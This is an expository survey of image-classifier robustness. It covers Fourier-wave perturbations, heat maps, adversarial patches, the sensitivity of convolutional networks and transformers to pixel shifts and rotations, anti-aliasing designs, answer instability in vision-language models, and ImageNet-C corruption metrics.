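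On a CIFAR-10 network, the most positively curved direction for *frog* is a pattern of scattered gashes. Adding or subtracting enough of it raises the *frog* logit until a picture of a bird becomes a frog. The most negatively curved direction for *ship* lowers the *ship* logit in the same way, while flat directions have almost no effect. For different images the curves have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in height. Roughly,

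$$z_j(x + tv) \approx z_j(x) + g(t), \quad g(t) = g(-t),$$

where $z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ and $g$ hardly depends on the image. The symmetry makes sense for natural photographs, since a black bird and a white bird have opposite contrast against a blue sky. On MNIST, where the digits always have the same contrast, it need not hold. A pattern that strongly raises one logit, whatever else the image shows, will move most images into that class.

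To show that networks also depend on these directions for their accuracy, the paper keeps only the components of the test images along a limited set of directions. A relatively small number of strongly curved directions is often enough to preserve most of a network's usual accuracy, while the same number of flat ones contributes little. DeepFool needs much larger perturbations when it is restricted to directions that help little with classification.

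If that is right, removing the sensitive directions should lower accuracy and leave the network vulnerable along those that remain. The paper tests this by shrinking 2,000 ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classifies them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.1%. DeepFool perturbations computed without the resizing flipped 41.65% of the images instead of all of them. At ten times their length, which is still only about 1.5% of the length of the image, they flipped 88.3%. Some of these flips come from the resizing, because any change from the prediction for the original photograph counts as a flip.

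These experiments give good evidence that networks with standard training are vulnerable along the same directions they use to classify images. They are weaker evidence that robustness always requires a large loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Paiton and colleagues was about 4.5 percentage points less accurate on unchanged CIFAR-10 images than one with standard training, and its decision boundaries were several times farther from the images. This is consistent with the paper, which claims only that a network can't become robust and keep its full accuracy without a more fundamental change to its architecture or training. Whether the patterns themselves are useful features is a separate dispute.

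### Single waves

Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. The Fourier transform computes how strong each wave is. Low-frequency waves have broad stripes and carry the overall shading, while high-frequency waves have narrow stripes and carry fine detail.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, derive a sensitivity to such waves from the structure of convolution. Take one row of $N$ pixels containing the wave $x_p = e^{2πikp/N}$, which repeats $k$ times across the row. (The complex exponential is a compact way to write a sine and a cosine together.) A convolution with weights $w_s$ turns it into

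$$\sum_s w_s\,x_{p+s} = \Big(\sum_s w_s\,e^{2πiks/N}\Big)\,x_p.$$

The factor in brackets doesn't depend on the position $p$, so the output is the same wave, only stronger or weaker and possibly shifted. The same holds in two dimensions if the grid of weights wraps around at the edges of the image.

In a stack of convolutions, these factors multiply. If each of ten layers doubles the strength of one wave and leaves another unchanged, the first ends up 1,024 times as strong relative to the second. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that for layers with a stride of one and no nonlinear functions between them, no perturbation of the same L2 length changes the output more than a single wave with suitable strengths in the colour channels. Larger strides and average pooling mix a few frequencies together, so the worst perturbation becomes a combination of a few waves. The proof doesn't cover ReLU or max pooling,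 so experiments are needed to test whether real networks behave this way.

Their attack adds one wave to all the colour channels of every image. To choose the wave, it tries each frequency on a batch of images and keeps the one with the highest flip rate. This requires only the predicted classes, with no gradients, logits or training data. It is also a much smaller search, over two whole numbers instead of 150,528 pixel values. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave for four networks:

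| Network | Noise, 10/255 | Wave, 10/255 | Noise, 20/255 | Wave, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 8.2% | 34.6% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.5% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 68.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.5% | 49.7% | 19.7% | 76.3% |
| DenseNet | 9.5% | 36.8% | 16.7% | 63.5% |

The best ready-made patterns from the 2016 study changed the class of 45.5% to 64.8% of images on these networks at 10/255, so the wave is only a little weaker. The lowest rate that Ye and colleagues report for transfer to transformers, about 13%, is barely higher than the rate that noise of the same magnitude causes on convolutional networks.

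On CIFAR-10, a wave chosen for each network changed the predicted class of 50.7% to 82.3% of images at 10/255, while noise changed 5.0% to 8.1%. Turning one fixed pixel white changed the class of almost no images. The one-pixel attack does better because it searches separately for each image. On MNIST, however, three of the four networks changed fewer than 0.5% of their predictions, even at 30/255.

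Fully connected networks mostly lacked the sensitive frequencies, which supports the idea that convolution is responsible for them. But the derivation doesn't predict which waves a trained network will amplify, which also depends on the training data. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, while those trained on photographs of house numbers were most sensitive to low ones.

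### The Fourier heat map

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, map a network's sensitivity to every frequency as follows:

1. Choose a frequency $(i, j)$, where the two numbers give the horizontal and vertical frequency, and build a wave $U_{i,j}$ with an L2 length of 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed length $v$, and by 1 or −1 at random, separately for each colour channel.
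3. Add the result to every test image and record the network's error rate.
4. Colour the point $(i, j)$ by that error rate, then repeat for every other frequency. The lowest frequencies are at the centre of the map.

For CIFAR-10 they used a length of 4 and 1,000 test images. That length is far greater than the boundary distances Paiton and colleagues found, so the map shows how a network responds to large changes in fixed directions, and a low error rate doesn't mean that no boundary is near.

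The network with standard training made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest. Noise restricted to a band of frequencies had similar effects. When this noise had an L2 length of 8 and contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the other two, but it did far worse than them when the noise contained only high frequencies.

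Yin and colleagues use this to explain a trade-off in accuracy on damaged images. Noise contains relatively more high frequencies than natural images do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low ones. The CIFAR-10 accuracies below are averages over five severity levels:

| Images | Standard training | Training on noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.26% | 93.69% | 87.25% |
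| Shot noise | 67.73% | 92.33% | 82.75% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 71.94% | 72.63% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.25% | 57.03% | 77.00% |

The trade-off is clearest for the network trained on noise, which loses 18 points of accuracy in fog and 25 at reduced contrast but less than 3 on unchanged images. The adversarially trained network loses 17 points in fog, about half of which matches its loss on unchanged images. It loses less at reduced contrast than on unchanged images, so that result doesn't show a particular weakness to low contrast.

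The effects of training a network on low-frequency noise also can't be predicted from frequency. Yin and colleagues added random noise to the training images, with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because most of the content of natural images is at low frequencies.

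The maps also suggest that adversarial perturbations are not inherently high-frequency, although they are commonly thought to be. Perturbations from projected gradient descent were spread across all frequencies for the standard CIFAR-10 network and were mostly low-frequency for the adversarially trained one. Removing fine detail, for example by JPEG compression, therefore shouldn't be expected to stop them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) similarly finds that, on ImageNet, perturbations for a transformer with standard training had more mid-range frequencies than those for an adversarially trained one.

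Drawing a heat map requires a separate set of predictions for every frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient with respect to the pixels and taking its Fourier transform, which gives the gradient with respect to every wave at once. Their method measures the response to very small waves, so its results may not match a heat map drawn with large ones. On ImageNet, most networks with standard training were most sensitive to middle frequencies, while a vision transformer was most sensitive to middle and high frequencies. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies.

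Researchers still use heat maps to find weaknesses that can't be seen in average accuracy. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, 2026) compared ways of removing 90% of the weights from a CIFAR-10 network. Two older methods raised the error rate by about 10% of its original value at low frequencies and by under 4% at high ones. A third raised it by 12% at low frequencies and 15% at high ones, while the new method raised it by 1.9% and 0.1%. *FastDINOv2* (2025) applies the map to a transformer that first learns from images without labels. Its faster training method reduces errors in most frequency bands but increases them between the middle and high frequencies.

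### Visible patches

An adversarial patch is a fixed pattern that covers a small part of the image. Its pixels can take any value and the rest of the image stays the same, so the patch is usually easy to see. Someone can print it as a sticker or poster and place it in front of a camera. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) studies how much the patch's position matters by pasting ten ready-made patches, each at three sizes, onto 50,000 ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart.

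Many patches are designed to make the classifier predict one particular class. *IAP* (2025) targets *toaster* on ImageNet with a square patch of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of the image. When the attack succeeds, the network gives *toaster* an average probability of 0.84. A round patch covering 11% of the image succeeded 99.2% of the time. These patches are harder to see than the usual printed kind because the method sets their position and colours to blend into the image.

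Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used techniques developed for convolutional networks to make patches that cause errors in recognising people, and found that the patches also worked on transformers. How well a transformer resisted them depended strongly on the amount of data in its initial training and on the training method.

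## Shifts, rotations and rescaling

A one-pixel shift is hard to see, but it can be a large perturbation by the usual norms. Suppose the left side of a 224 by 224 image is black and the right side is white. Moving the edge between them one pixel to the left changes 224 pixels from black to white. With three color channels scaled from 0 to 1, this change has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √672, or about 26, which is more than twice the L2 norm of changing every value by 8/255. Limits on the norm therefore exclude many changes that people barely notice.

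### Stride and aliasing

Convolutional networks seem well suited to ignoring shifts. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so when the image moves one pixel to the right, the output does too. Many networks then apply global average pooling, which replaces each grid of outputs with its average. An average doesn't depend on where the values are, so the logits should stay the same, apart from effects at the edges of the image.

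Stride breaks this argument because it discards some of the outputs. Suppose a detector gives 1 at the exact position of a thin feature and 0 everywhere else, and the network keeps only every second value:

| Position of the feature | Detector output | Values kept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shifted by two pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

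After a one-pixel shift, the later layers receive no sign of the feature. After two pixels, it is back.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) use the sampling theorem to explain the problem. Regular samples capture a signal fully only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. With a stride of two, the finest wave the samples can represent repeats every four pixels. Finer detail appears in the samples as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing.

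A detector with a broader, smoother response avoids the problem. If its output $r(x)$ has no frequencies above the limit, the kept samples $r(x_i)$ determine it everywhere through a fixed interpolation function $B$:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\,r(x_i), \quad \text{so} \quad \sum_x r(x) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is the sum of $B$ over all positions. The sum of the samples is then a constant fraction of the full sum, which a shift doesn't change.

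A network's combined stride is the product of its layers' strides. Azulay and Weiss report that InceptionResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, has a combined stride of 60 pixels in each direction, so its structure guarantees the same output for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. They also trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the predicted class in fewer than 5% of cases, and this percentage rose for deeper layers.

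### Moving an image by one pixel

To measure how often such changes occur, Azulay and Weiss took six ready-trained networks and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made pairs of nearly identical images in four ways:

- They cut a random square from the photograph, as in training, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
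- They did the same but filled the background with colours blended from the photograph.
- They kept the small photograph in place on black and enlarged it by one pixel.

In the worst cases, the predicted class changed for almost 30% of the images. Ordinary crops gave much lower rates. The table shows the rates for five of the networks, with the software library that supplied each one:

| Network | Ordinary crop | Small photograph on black |
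|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

On ordinary crops, one version of ResNet-50 has more than twice the rate of the other, so the type of network alone doesn't determine the rate.

Azulay and Weiss acknowledge that a small photograph on a black background is unlike anything in the training data, but argue that a network truly unaffected by shifts would be unaffected for any image. They also show that this mismatch with the training data explains much of the difference between the rates. When the embedded photograph was about 220 pixels in size, close to the networks' usual input size, a one-pixel change altered the class about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate for the newer networks was about 30%.

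A photograph can be unusual even without a black border. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each photograph was by comparing it with its ten most similar training images, using the numbers that ResNet-50 computes just before its last layer. With ordinary crops, the flip rate was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30% for the least typical. Photographers tend to centre their subject, and most ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the dog's face. A network can learn to ignore shifts in such close-ups without learning to ignore them in pictures of a distant dog among other objects. The 30% rate is therefore realistic for unusual compositions but too high for typical photographs.

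### Searching over shifts and rotations

A single fixed shift does not show how many images have some small shift or rotation that causes an error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, searched for one. They rotated each image by an angle θ of up to 30 degrees about its centre and then shifted it by up to about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on their ImageNet images. A pixel at $(u, v)$ moves to

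$$(u\cos θ - v\sin θ + δ_u,\; u\sin θ + v\cos θ + δ_v).$$

These positions are rarely whole numbers, so the program blends neighbouring pixels, and it fills empty corners with black.

Only three numbers describe the change, so a grid search can try a representative set of combinations. With 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, there are 775 per image. Engstrom and colleagues compared this search with one random choice, the worst of ten random choices, and 200 steps of projected gradient descent on the three numbers. These are the accuracies of networks with standard training:

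| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random choice | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as a single random guess. Plots of the loss against shift and angle show that this is because the surface has many low peaks, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on one of them. A search over thousands of pixel values has many more directions in which to escape such a peak. Aliasing may contribute to the peaks, since features can vanish and return as the image moves. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is little help. The angles that cause errors do not form one continuous range, so testing only the largest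 rotation would miss many of them.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. With shifts alone, the grid search reduced accuracy to 66.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.4% on ImageNet, compared with 24.7% and 45.0% for rotations alone. This comparison depends on the chosen limits, and 30 degrees is a fairly large rotation. Standard training on both datasets also includes randomly placed crops, so the network is trained on shifted images. When the networks were trained without those crops, accuracy under shifts alone fell to 46.1% and 45.2%.

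Lost corners do not explain the errors, because the grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet when Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black margin wide enough to keep everything in the frame. Adversarial training with an L-infinity limit didn't help much. Under the grid search, the CIFAR-10 network trained this way had an accuracy of 6.0%, and the MNIST network had 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an MNIST network with standard training.

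Training on the transformations themselves works better, especially if each step uses the worst of ten random transformations of each image. This raised accuracy under the grid search to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy on unchanged images, but training took about six times as long. Adding a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image raised the best results to 82% and 56%, but multiplied the computation needed for each prediction.

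### Shifts like those of a camera

When a camera turns slightly, the picture loses a strip of the scene on one side and gains a new strip on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by resizing ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224-by-224-pixel window across them. They used 1,000 photographs in which the main object stays fully visible wherever the window is.

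Consistency is the share of cases in which a random shift leaves the predicted class unchanged. Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same under every shift within a set limit. Both measures count an unchanged prediction even if it is wrong.

The output can be the predicted class or the network's internal representation, which is the list of numbers it computes for the image before assigning a class. Other programs often use these numbers for tasks such as image search. Shifman and Weiss counted a representation as changed if a different image became the most similar one among about 1,300 others from the same class.

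| Network | Class, random 1-pixel shift | Class, worst shift up to 1 pixel | Class, worst shift up to 9 pixels | Most similar image, worst shift up to 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 99.1% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-text pairs, and DINOv2 is a transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. AFC is a convolutional network designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts, in which pixels that move off one side of the image reappear on the opposite side.

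For ResNet-50, a random one-pixel shift changed the predicted class 5.5% of the time, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured on ordinary crops with the PyTorch version. Random nine-pixel shifts changed it only a little more often, 8.4% of the time for ResNet-50 and 4.1% for DINOv2. The worst-case figures fall much faster as the distance limit grows, partly because a larger limit allows many more shifts to choose from.

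Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images in the best models. That figure counts images whose most similar image changed, rather than images whose predicted class changed. For DINOv2, the worst one-pixel shift changed the most similar image for 37.6% of photographs, but changed the predicted class for only 6.5%. The test for representations is very strict. If two pictures of golf balls are almost equally similar to a third, a tiny change in the numbers can reverse their order. Measuring directly how far the representation moved would show whether the change matters for other uses.

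### Blurring before sampling

The simplest way to prevent aliasing is to remove stride. Azulay and Weiss trained a small CIFAR-10 network without stride, and shifting an image on a black background did not change its output. The network was about 80% accurate, similar to a comparable network with stride. For larger images, though, keeping every position takes too much memory and computation.

A cheaper method is to blur each layer's output before discarding samples. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, illustrates this with max pooling, which keeps the larger value of each pair. In this example, the row wraps around at its ends:

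| | Original | Shifted by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Ordinary max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Without blur, the sum doubles from 2 to 4. With blur, it is 3 in both cases.

In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, blurring over two, three and five pixels increased consistency by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points. Doubling the number of layers increased it by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy on unshifted images by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although it removes detail. Blurring adds no trainable weights and little computation.

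Blurring only partly solves the problem, because a shift still changes the individual values, and the next ReLU can then make their sums unequal. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which blurring and sampling produce 0, 4, 4, 0 before a shift and 1, 6, 1, 0 after it. Both sum to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value before ReLU, the sums become 0 and 1. In Azulay and Weiss's tests of Zhang's networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class of about 15% of small photographs on a black background, and up to 20% of unusual photographs with ordinary crops.

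### Choosing the same samples

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduces adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses the samples to keep based on the image. A stride of two allows four sampling grids, depending on whether sampling starts at an even or odd row and column. The method computes all four and keeps the one with the largest norm. In the detector example, it would keep the even positions before the one-pixel shift and the odd positions after it, so the sum would be 1 both times. The kept values are identical apart from their position, so ReLU cannot introduce a difference.

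This sampling gives 100% consistency under cyclic shifts, even before training. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-18's consistency under random cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels from 80.4% to 100%, and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. With ordinary crops and black padding on CIFAR-10, however, four networks had a consistency of 92.5% to 95.2% with the new sampling, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% without it. Adding blur raised the best result to 96.3%. The new pixels at the border change the nearby outputs, and each layer spreads the difference further across the image.

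A guarantee for cyclic shifts doesn't cover real camera motion, which is not cyclic. AFC's guarantee is for cyclic shifts, and realistic shifts still change some of its predictions.

Shifman and Weiss instead score every possible crop of an image with a fixed formula and give the network only the highest-scoring one. If two shifted versions of a photograph both contain that crop, and neither contains a higher-scoring one, the network receives exactly the same input for both. The formula does not have to locate the object, and even a random filter works.

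For an image of $n$ by $n$ pixels, crops of $k$ by $k$ and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the share of images whose output some shift can change is at most

$$1 - \left(\frac{n - k + 1 - 2Δ}{n - k + 1 + 2Δ}\right)^2.$$

With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and Δ = 1, the shifted versions together contain 87 crop positions in each direction, of which 83 appear in every version. If the best crop is equally likely to be at any position, the probability that every version contains it is (83/87)², or 91%. For shifts of up to nine pixels, this probability falls to 42%.

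The measured robustness is higher because a network often gives two different crops the same class. Using a filter that favours regions with a contrasting centre, the method raised DINOv2's worst-case robustness for the predicted class from 93.5% to 98.8% at one pixel and from 84.2% to 89.5% at nine pixels.

The method needs no retraining, but the network receives only 39% of the image area. Shifman and Weiss say the loss of accuracy is about 1%. That is roughly right for DINOv2, whose accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, but two sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, lost 4.5 and 5.4 percentage points with the same filter.

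### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Whole-pixel methods do not cover movements of a fraction of a pixel. After a half-pixel shift, every pixel has a new value, and no choice of grid recovers the old ones. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, address this in a transformer. Cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride as wide as a patch, so transformers have an aliasing problem too. Their design shrinks the image in smaller steps, filters out high frequencies before each one, and uses a form of attention whose output simply moves with the image. They applied it to XCiT-Small, an existing transformer, and compared it with adaptive sampling under cyclic shifts on ImageNet:

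| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version also had the highest worst-case accuracy under realistic shifts of up to six pixels, although its design doesn't guarantee this. It took seven times as long to train as the original, mostly because the filtering repeatedly converts the data to frequencies and back.

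Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, leaves the network unchanged and averages its outputs over four positions of the patch grid. This takes about four times as long and gives small improvements in tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. Ercan did not test the method on classification.

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) replaces pooling in convolutional networks with a step that finds the largest value in a layer's output and describes the rest relative to its position. Like adaptive sampling, this gives 100% consistency under cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 with this step reached 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5% with adaptive sampling. The pooling step takes about ten times as long with either method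 as with ordinary max pooling, and about one and a half times as long with blurring.

Another weakness of older networks such as VGG-16 is that their last layers use separate weights for each position. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) replace those layers with global average pooling. The average relative loss under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05, and the network shrank from about 138 million weights to 14 million. They attribute the remaining periodic pattern of errors to the stride of the pooling layers.

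### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so for them a flip is a changed answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly confirms that a picture shows two monarch butterflies, but answers "no" after a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left. The probability of "yes" swings widely as the shift varies, so the change isn't just the result of a near tie between "yes" and "no".

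Their main tests use questions with short, fixed answers and no random sampling of the output. The table shows results for two commercial models on 560 items from NaturalBench, a set of simple-looking questions that models often get wrong. For each model, the first figure is the share of all changed images that led the model to give a new answer, and the second is the share of original images for which at least one change led to a new answer.

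| Change to the image | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal cyclic shift, up to 16 pixels | 8% / 19% | 7% / 17% |
| Padding or cropping, up to 16 pixels | 8% / 18% | 7% / 17% |
| Rescaling to 90% | 8% / 8% | 6% / 6% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees either way | 8% / 15% | 8% / 16% |

Five open models gave similar results for shifts, changing their answers for 4% to 8% of the shifted images. On three other sets of questions, including one about scanned documents, shifts changed at least one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers for 17% to 25% of images, so the difficulty of NaturalBench doesn't fully explain the instability.

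The rotation figures are harder to interpret because rotating a picture can change the correct answer to a question about direction. In a separate test with rotations of up to 360 degrees, Rosenfeld and colleagues sorted the questions by whether orientation mattered. Answers changed more often for questions where it did, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

These models are no longer current, but *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested newer ones and found that another barely visible change, a slight shift in exposure, could still change the final answer.

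## Blur, weather, compression and other common corruptions

Cameras, weather and file formats damage photographs without anyone trying to change the predicted class. Researchers usually measure the effect of this damage by average accuracy over many images, rather than by looking for the worst case within a limit. The standard test is ImageNet-C, a damaged copy of the ImageNet test photographs.

### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

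Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on the lens, fog and changes in brightness.
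- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, ranging from barely noticeable to nearly destroying the image, so there are 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Where possible, the corruptions vary randomly between photographs, so the fog, for example, differs from one to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on these corruptions, and provide four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning a method before testing it.

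### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet's own value is 100% by definition.

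Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 50% and 65%, which add up to 225%. AlexNet's average in fog was 81.9%, so its five rates add up to 409.5%, and the network's corruption error is 225/409.5, or 55%. Suppose the network's error rates on JPEG images are 30%, 32%, 34%, 40% and 49%, which add up to 185%. AlexNet's total is 303.5%, so the corruption error is 61%. The average of the two corruption errors is 58%. The network makes fewer errors on JPEG images than in fog, but its corruption error is higher on them because AlexNet's total is lower by a larger proportion.

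A second measure, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error rate on unchanged images before dividing. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from this that robustness to corruption had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the gains came from higher accuracy in general. But the relative measure favours weak networks, which have less accuracy to lose. Averaged over the 15 types, corruption lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 points from 56.5% and ResNet-50's by about 37 points from 76.1%, so ResNet-50 kept a larger share of its accuracy.

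Published mCE values are comparable only if they use the same baseline. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides each model's errors by those of a large version of CLIP instead of AlexNet's. On driving scenes, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 has an mCE of 1.65, meaning 65% more errors than the large version. *ODF-Net* (2026) uses the name mCE for error rates that are not divided by a baseline's.

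### Changes from frame to frame

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay the same under much smaller changes. It turns each photograph into a sequence of about 30 frames, for example by sliding it one pixel at a time or gradually brightening it. There are ten types of change. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, with $F_i$ changes of class in sequence $i$, it is

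$$\text{FP} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

In noise sequences, each frame after the first has fresh noise, so its prediction is compared with that of the first, unchanged frame rather than the previous one. If the predictions are *cat*, *dog*, *dog*, *dog*, *dog*, comparing consecutive frames gives one class change in four comparisons, while comparing each later frame with the first gives four.

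Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide by AlexNet's flip probability and call this ratio the "flip rate", so it is not the share of images whose class changes. Undoing the division for ResNet-50 gives flip probabilities of about 3% per step for brightness, 5% for one-pixel shifts, 7% for rotation, 11% for rescaling and 17% for shot noise. Shifman and Weiss found a similar figure for shifts with the same type of network.

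Networks rank differently on the two tests. VGG-19 has a higher mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9% compared with 84.7%) but changes its predictions less often from frame to frame. ImageNet-P doesn't use the true classes, so a network that gave every image the same class would get a perfect score.

### Results by type and severity

The table gives the 2019 results for each corruption, averaged over the five severities. The last column is ResNet-50's error rate, calculated by multiplying AlexNet's error rate by ResNet-50's corruption error. ResNet-50's error rate on unchanged images was 23.9%.

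| Corruption | AlexNet, error rate | ResNet-50, corruption error | ResNet-50, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80% | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82% | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83% | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75% | 62% |
| Glass blur | 82.6% | 89% | 74% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78% | 61% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80% | 64% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78% | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75% | 62% |
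| Fog | 81.9% | 66% | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57% | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71% | 61% |
| Elastic stretching | 64.6% | 85% | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77% | 47% |

Noise and glass blur caused the most errors, and brightness changes caused the fewest. Elastic stretching had the second-highest normalised corruption error but one of the lower raw error rates, so the normalised figures don't show which corruption is worst for a network.

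Convolutional networks with standard training still lose a lot of accuracy on corrupted images. In *ODF-Net*, a ResNet-50 trained only on undamaged CIFAR-10 images classified an average of 50.4% of images correctly across the severities of glass blur, and a smaller ResNet-18 classified 52.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the ResNet-50's accuracy was 43.5% under motion blur, 44.8% in snow and 46.7% under elastic stretching.

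In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) report accuracy at every severity for a model trained on far more data. They tested classifiers built on the image encoder of CLIP, a transformer from 2021 with about 86 million weights. The classifier in the table first scores an image on a list of named concepts, then computes the class from those scores. Four of the corruptions come from ImageNet-C or its CIFAR-10 version, and the fifth covers part of the image with a patch.

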